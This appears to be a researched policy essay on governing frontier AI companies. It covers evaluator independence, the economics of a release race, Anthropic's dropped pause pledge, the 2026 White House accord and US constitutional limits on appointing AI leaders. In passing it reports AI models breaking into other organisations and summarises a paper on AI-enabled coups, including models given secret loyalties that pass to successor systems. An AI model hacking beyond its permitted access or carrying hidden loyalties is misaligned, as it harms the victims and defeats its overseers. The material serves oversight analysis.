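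Companies also have good reasons to keep some things secret, since a complete account of how a model works could help a competitor or a criminal. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors receive secure access to non-public information, and defines four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how thorough an audit was. Its audits would cover how a company makes safety decisions and uses models internally, both of which mattered in the 2026 incidents.

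None of this access lets an evaluator delay a model, and a public report may come out after the release. A developer could make evaluators more useful by having them brief the SSC or the trustees in private as soon as they find something serious.

### Independent on paper

Stock exchanges generally call a director independent if that person doesn't work for the company and has no important financial or family ties to it. Financial economists have found that many directors who pass this test are still close to management.

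Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim examined the boards of large American companies for social ties to the chief executive, such as having attended the same university or served in the same branch of the military. By the usual definition, 87% of the boards were independent, but the share fell to 62% when Hwang and Kim also counted social ties. The boards without such ties paid chief executives less and linked pay and dismissal more closely to performance.

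Lauren Cohen, Andrea Frazzini and Christopher Malloy examined stock analysts who later became directors of companies they had covered. About 82% of these analysts' earlier recommendations were to buy the company's shares, compared with 57% for other analysts. The companies that appointed them were also more likely to have managers on the committee that nominates directors, as Anthropic now does.

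Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of directors who had joined a board after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, the chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance. Nearly all the directors of Anthropic and OpenAI joined after their chief executives. But the measure may exaggerate the problem at Anthropic, because the Trust chose several of its directors.

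These studies concern pay and profits, so they are indirect evidence about safety. They also can't show that the ties caused the weaker oversight, because powerful chief executives may both attract friendly directors and be hard to dismiss. Still, a director who hesitates to dismiss a friend for poor results would probably also hesitate to dismiss them over the risk of an accident.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Overseers who share the founders' concern about AI may take a warning more seriously than outsiders would, but they may also be too ready to believe that the founders have already dealt with the problem.

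Outside evaluators face a similar problem because the developers choose them. METR says it takes no payment for assessing risk, but developers give it free access to their models, and it could do little of this work without their cooperation. The field is also very small. METR grew out of the research centre founded by Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee who now sits on OpenAI's SSC. He may well be the best person for that seat, but any blind spot shared by people with his background could affect the trustees, the committee and the evaluators at once.

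An experiment on factory pollution suggests a remedy. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For some factories, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. These auditors filed far fewer false reports of compliance, and their factories then reduced their pollution.

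AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could choose the evaluators. Assigning evaluators at random would be difficult while only a few organisations can do the work, but two or three would be enough to recheck evaluations at random. For directors, a simpler reform would be to keep managers off the nominating committee.

### Why two cautious companies may both release

Suppose two developers each have a new model ready. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them in billions of dollars, including profits and how much their leaders value avoiding an accident.

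| | Company B waits | Company B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company A waits | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −4, B gets 5 |
| Company A releases | A gets 5, B gets −4 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A knew that B would wait, A would wait too, because waiting would be worth 6 and releasing only 5. But a company that waits alone loses customers and still faces the danger from its rival's model. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that B will wait. Waiting is then worth an average of 4 to A (80% of 6, minus 20% of 4), while releasing is worth 4.2 (80% of 5, plus 20% of 1), so A releases. B reasons the same way, and each gets 1 instead of the 6 it would have had if both had waited. Replacing the leaders with trustees who had the same values and information would not change the result.

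A would wait if it trusted B more. If evaluators inside B raised A's confidence that B would wait to 90%, waiting would be worth 5 to A and releasing 4.6. A large lead would also make A more willing to wait. If A were so far ahead that waiting while B released left it with 0 instead of −4, it would wait whenever it was more than 50% sure that B would too.

But suppose releasing alone were worth 8 instead of 5. Each company would then release even if it knew the other would wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and evaluators can't solve it by confirming that a rival is waiting. The companies would need a rule that penalised whoever released first.

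### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the policy's 2025 rules, the board approved changes after consulting the trustees, who had no vote.

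Anthropic's reason, as its co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME, was that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping would not help anyone. The world might even be less safe if less careful companies then set the pace.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told TIME that he worried about the loss of clear thresholds, because danger could then grow gradually without any single moment that raised an alarm. The change would also make A's promise less effective in the example above. If A firmly promised to wait and B believed it, B would wait too. An exception for close competition gives B much less to rely on, and the promise is most needed when competition is close. Anthropic could reply that no rival had matched its original pledge in more than two years.

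Anthropic takes the same position on slowing down in its prospectus, according to Mowshowitz. As he reads it, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic's plans depend on AI that helps build better AI, and that the company would lose to rivals without such AI. Amodei had written in September that developers should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

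In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei says that halting AI development is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would discover this or why he would then stop. The promise also depends on management's own judgment, which the trustees and directors are supposed to check.

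### Why some delays did happen

Developers accepted some delays in 2026. OpenAI paused parts of its training in the summer and shelved a model in September. Anthropic announced in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated training tasks) for several weeks.

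Several things probably made these delays easier. Both companies' models had already broken into other organisations, so the case for delay didn't depend on a small chance of something unprecedented. Governments and the public were watching. The two leading developers also slowed some of their work at around the same time, so neither had to fear that the other would pull ahead. This helped even without an agreement, because each could see that the other was in trouble.

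The delays were also short and left existing products on sale. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and a delay that long would cost a developer far more than one of a few weeks. As far as the public can tell, managers wanted most of these delays, so overseers did not have to impose them.

Outlook India reports that Elon Musk has suggested research is unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would burden developers less than stopping research, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and neither would a veto limited to releases.

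Developers could instead each pledge to delay a dangerous model if their main rivals do the same and evaluators confirm the delay. In the first version of the example, this pledge would let both companies wait without the risk of waiting alone. Competition law is an obstacle because an agreement between rivals to hold back products can look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown.

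## How far can a democratic government go in choosing or binding AI companies' leaders?

A democratic government can require AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to audits, but choosing who runs the companies is much harder. In the United States, the Constitution protects owners' property and companies' speech. Since June 2026 it has also stopped Congress from protecting most regulators against dismissal by the president, so a federal official with power over AI companies would probably have to please the president.

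### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each promised to have:

- controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems
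- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no common testing method. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". According to its text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), turning these steps into law later "may make sense".

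Five days later Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted in October that nothing published gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord. Clayton has since said it is considering mandatory incident reports. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he cited incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents had submitted to the State Department during testing.

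Officials and the companies met again on 3 December and set dates. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

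The dates will make it easier to see which companies have kept the promise. But a company could meet all of them without changing who decides on a release, because the accord does not let the committee halt one. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Elon Musk controls the election of most directors, so members of an independent committee could lose their seats for displeasing him.

### Which laws bind people, and which bind companies?

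The binding laws mostly put their duties on the company.

| Law | Main duties | Who pays the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, including internal governance practices that make sure staff apply it | The company, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar framework, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours | The company, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
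| The European Union's AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents | The company, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's frontier AI statute also applies to the developer. None of these laws makes a chief executive personally liable for a reckless release. In the hypothetical release decision, releasing on time was worth $2 billion to shareholders, so a $1 million fine would hardly matter. The state laws are more useful for putting a company's promises on record, so that prosecutors, shareholders and journalists can compare them with what it did.

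Europe comes closest to assigning responsibility to particular people. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to make senior executives responsible for managing severe risks and to make a board committee or another independent body responsible for overseeing them. But the code is voluntary. Most leading developers signed it, while Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the AI Act, but it can organise its leadership differently.

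The AI Act also lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This gives the Commission more power over releases than the three American states have given themselves. But the power covers only the European market, so a developer could keep using the model elsewhere, including in its own laboratory.

Congress may add national rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would originally have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that stricter state laws would survive under changes outlined in November by the Democrat Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors.

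*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed an AI law and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them.

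### Property and speech

In 1816 New Hampshire tried to take over the board of Dartmouth College, a private institution, by passing a law that raised the number of trustees from 12 to 21 and let the governor and his council choose the new ones. The Supreme Court held in 1819 that the college's charter was a contract the state could not rewrite. States then began reserving the right to change the charters they granted, as Delaware does in its corporation law. Delaware could therefore probably require public directors at the AI companies it charters, but those companies could reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did when it moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

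The Constitution's Contracts Clause restricts states but not Congress, so a national law is more promising than a state one. The main obstacle to a national law is the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property. A law that took half of a company's stock, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, would face a serious challenge, although its supporters could defend it as a tax. Adding a public director would reduce shareholders' control without taking their money, so they would have a weaker claim for compensation.

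A president also can't install managers on his own authority. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and his commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. The Supreme Court ruled that Truman needed authority from Congress. Trump's golden share in U.S. Steel needed no new law because the companies agreed to it.

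Even if a government gained power over an AI company, the First Amendment would limit how it could use that power. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a social media platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a balance of opinion it prefers. Courts have not settled how far this protects the output of an AI model. A rule against helping people build biological weapons would be much easier to defend than one about the political opinions in a model's output. Courts may also block some disclosure rules. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.

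### When a company becomes part of the government

If Congress created an AI company and kept control of its board, the Constitution would bind the company as it binds a government agency. The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused to let the artist Michael Lebron put up a billboard attacking the Coors brewing family in New York's Penn Station because the billboard was political. A private company may normally turn down an advertisement, and the law that created Amtrak said it was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes.

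The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, regardless of what the law called it. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue public goals, and the government had kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The president chose six of the nine. The Court contrasted Amtrak with Comsat, a satellite company where the president chose only three of 15 directors, and with Conrail, a freight railway where the government's board majority was due to end once the company had repaid enough of its debt.

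The ruling would give users of a national AI company some protection, since they could sue if its chief executive made the model refuse to criticise the president. The ruling would not apply to a private developer with a few public directors or a government veto. Officials who pressured such a company to suppress speech could still violate the First Amendment themselves, but someone would have to discover and prove the pressure.

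### Can a public appointee resist the president?

For 91 years, Congress could create commissions whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court ended this on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, without claiming that she had done anything wrong. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the commission exercises executive power, which belongs to the president, so he must be able to dismiss its members at will.

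The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies without cause. Under the *Slaughter* opinion, an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A commission with legal power to block AI releases would almost certainly meet that description.

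The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day, upholding its governors' protection in *Trump v. Cook* because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". In an earlier order, quoted in Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*, the Court had traced that tradition to the First and Second Banks of the United States, both founded before 1820. A new AI commission could copy the Federal Reserve's structure, but it would lack the history on which the Court based the exception.

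Congress might still be able to protect the term of a public director on a private company's board, because a director who casts one vote in 15 on a company's business does not enforce a law against anyone. Ballotpedia quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as writing that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power". No court has decided whether that reasoning covers such a director. Calling an oversight body private won't help, because in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down special job protection for the members of a nominally private board that supervises auditors.

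Congress can still make dismissals less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, and a requirement for a supermajority. Suppose a five-member commission must approve the release of any model with a severe risk rating, and three members object. If a majority of the remaining members is enough, the president can dismiss all three, and the other two will approve the release. If approval always takes four votes, the president must also get the Senate to confirm two replacements.

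The same rule backfires if a company may go ahead unless the commission objects, because the president could dismiss enough members to leave the commission unable to object. This is another reason to require explicit approval for the most dangerous releases.

Presidents can't dismiss state officials such as the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who negotiated the conditions on OpenAI's restructuring and answer to their own states' voters. The Trump administration has instead attacked state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

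### Picking leaders for loyalty

Lau and colleagues describe a case in which a president influenced who led a company without any legal power over its board. In their account, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on, resigned on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board was reportedly preparing to remove him, and on 17 November it said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, pressed the directors to reconsider, and they reinstated Huang unanimously on 23 November.

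President Trump said Nvidia's board "decided to do what we wanted them to do" when it reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* adds that Trump is close to Huang and owns Nvidia shares. The directors had other reasons to change their minds, since Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value and many employees and investors wanted Huang back. Still, investigations into Nvidia's chip exports were continuing when the White House assured the board that his return posed no security risk. If a government formally appointed chief executives, it would at least have to take public responsibility for the choice.

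Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department suggests how a government might use a formal power to replace a company's leaders. In early 2026 the department insisted on the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and defence secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

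Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government was probably punishing the company for its public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Emil Michael, who had led the talks for the department, became one of the four leaders of Trump's AI task force that October.

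The department had a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. But it could have bought from someone else without trying to drive away Anthropic's other customers. If the government could have dismissed Dario Amodei, it could have installed a chief executive who accepted its terms, and a court would have had no refusal to protect.

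Loyal leaders could be more dangerous at an AI developer than at a steel company. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought start from the fact that anyone who seizes power has needed the help of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do those people's work, that check would weaken. The paper describes three ways this could happen:

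- A head of state or company openly replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
- Someone with control over training gives a model a secret loyalty, which it might pass on to the later models it helps to build.
- A small group keeps the most powerful systems for itself and uses them to plan, persuade or hack.

The argument concerns systems much more capable than today's, and it applies to company founders as well as presidents. Its suggested remedies include having outsiders test models for hidden loyalties and ensuring that more than one group has access to the strongest models, but a loyalist chief executive would be well placed to prevent both.

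The evidence about ordinary public jobs is better. Emanuele Colonnelli, Mounu Prem and Edoardo Teso compared the supporters of Brazilian local candidates who narrowly won with the supporters of those who narrowly lost. The two groups should otherwise have been similar, because chance largely decides very close elections. Winners' supporters were considerably more likely to get public jobs, and politicians tended to choose less qualified people when they hired supporters.

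Something similar happened in Poland, where the state-controlled oil company Orlen got a new head in 2018, Daniel Obajtek, a former small-town mayor from the governing party. Three years later Orlen bought the publisher of 20 of Poland's 24 main regional newspapers, and many of their editors soon lost their jobs. Voters ended the party's majority in 2023, and Obajtek left early the next year. Elections did provide a check, but it took almost six years. A loyalist running a leading AI developer could do much more damage in that time.

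### Leaders whom nobody elected

When AI companies choose their own leaders, voters have no say in who runs them. Seven founders hold most of the general vote at Anthropic, its trustees elect their own successors, and one man controls Meta. These people decide how quickly to release systems that could endanger others or put them out of work. In November 2025 an interviewer on the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. He said that no one had, and that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making such decisions.

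Private leaders are bound by the law, and voters can change the law without choosing the leaders. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters said AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That is a strong reason for Congress to act, but election results show little about who voters think should run a laboratory. Many of those voters may also have cared more about the data centre near their home than about dangerous models.

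Rules about conduct have an advantage over public appointments. A law that requires certain tests applies to every chief executive, whatever party they support, and a company can challenge an unfair application in court. A politician who picks a chief executive rarely has to explain why. But the rules work only if someone who knows what is happening inside the company is willing to report it. This is the best argument for reserving a minority of board seats for public directors with a clear right to pass safety information to regulators, even though earlier public directors achieved little.

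Having several separately governed companies also gives some protection against a bad leader, whoever chose that person. If one government body appointed the leaders of every developer, it could stop a dangerous race between the companies, but a faction that captured that body would control all of them.

### Dividing the power to appoint

Governments have tried to make public appointments harder for one politician to control. The table compares four methods.

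| Method | Where a version exists | How a determined government could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by the legislature | Britain's budget watchdog | Win a majority in the legislature |
| Staggered terms | The US Federal Trade Commission | Dismiss members early, or stay in power long enough |
| Several appointing bodies | German public television | Gain influence over enough of those bodies |
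| Citizens' panels | Irish constitutional reform | Control the shortlist or the information the panel receives |

Confirmation works best when it also covers dismissal. The British finance minister needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the leaders of the Office for Budget Responsibility. Congress can't require similar consent for dismissals. In 1926 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the president could dismiss a postmaster, and *Slaughter* reaffirmed the president's power to dismiss officials.

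Staggered terms keep a president from quickly appointing a majority of a commission only if the terms are long. On a seven-member commission where one seat comes up each year, a president fills four seats, a majority, in a four-year term. With nine members serving staggered nine-year terms, a one-term president would be one seat short of a majority, but a two-term president would fill eight of the nine seats. Staggering causes no delay if the president can dismiss members at will.

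Dividing appointments between institutions is stronger, because no single election changes them all. In 2009 politicians on a governing board of the German broadcaster ZDF refused to extend its editor-in-chief's contract, which critics saw as an attempt to control the news. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state may hold at most a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. Churches, trade unions and other groups supply most of the rest. The United States has less room to divide appointments this way in a federal agency, because under *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) Congress can't itself appoint members of a commission that enforces the law.

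A citizens' panel consists of people chosen at random, like a jury, so nobody can pack it with allies. Ireland used one with 99 members to study its constitutional ban on abortion. They heard experts and campaigners over several months and recommended a change in 2017. The next year, 66% of voters approved the repeal of the ban. But members of a citizens' panel would know little about running an AI company, so they would be better at questioning shortlisted candidates in public and rejecting an obvious loyalist than at finding a good chief executive.

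In the United States, these methods may be easiest to combine outside the government. Suppose an AI company had a trust like Anthropic's with nine trustees. State attorneys general from both parties would choose three, a group of universities three, and a citizens' panel three. Each trustee would serve one six-year term, and only a court could remove them, for serious misconduct. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board similarly serve a single eight-year term, and only the EU's highest court can remove them.

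No government would appoint a majority of these trustees, so the trust should fall outside the *Lebron* rule. The trustees would elect directors rather than enforce federal law, so the president would have no obvious power to dismiss them. The arrangement could still produce deadlock, or bland candidates whom nobody strongly opposes. It would also need the company's consent, which a government could seek when the company wants something from it, as OpenAI did when it restructured.
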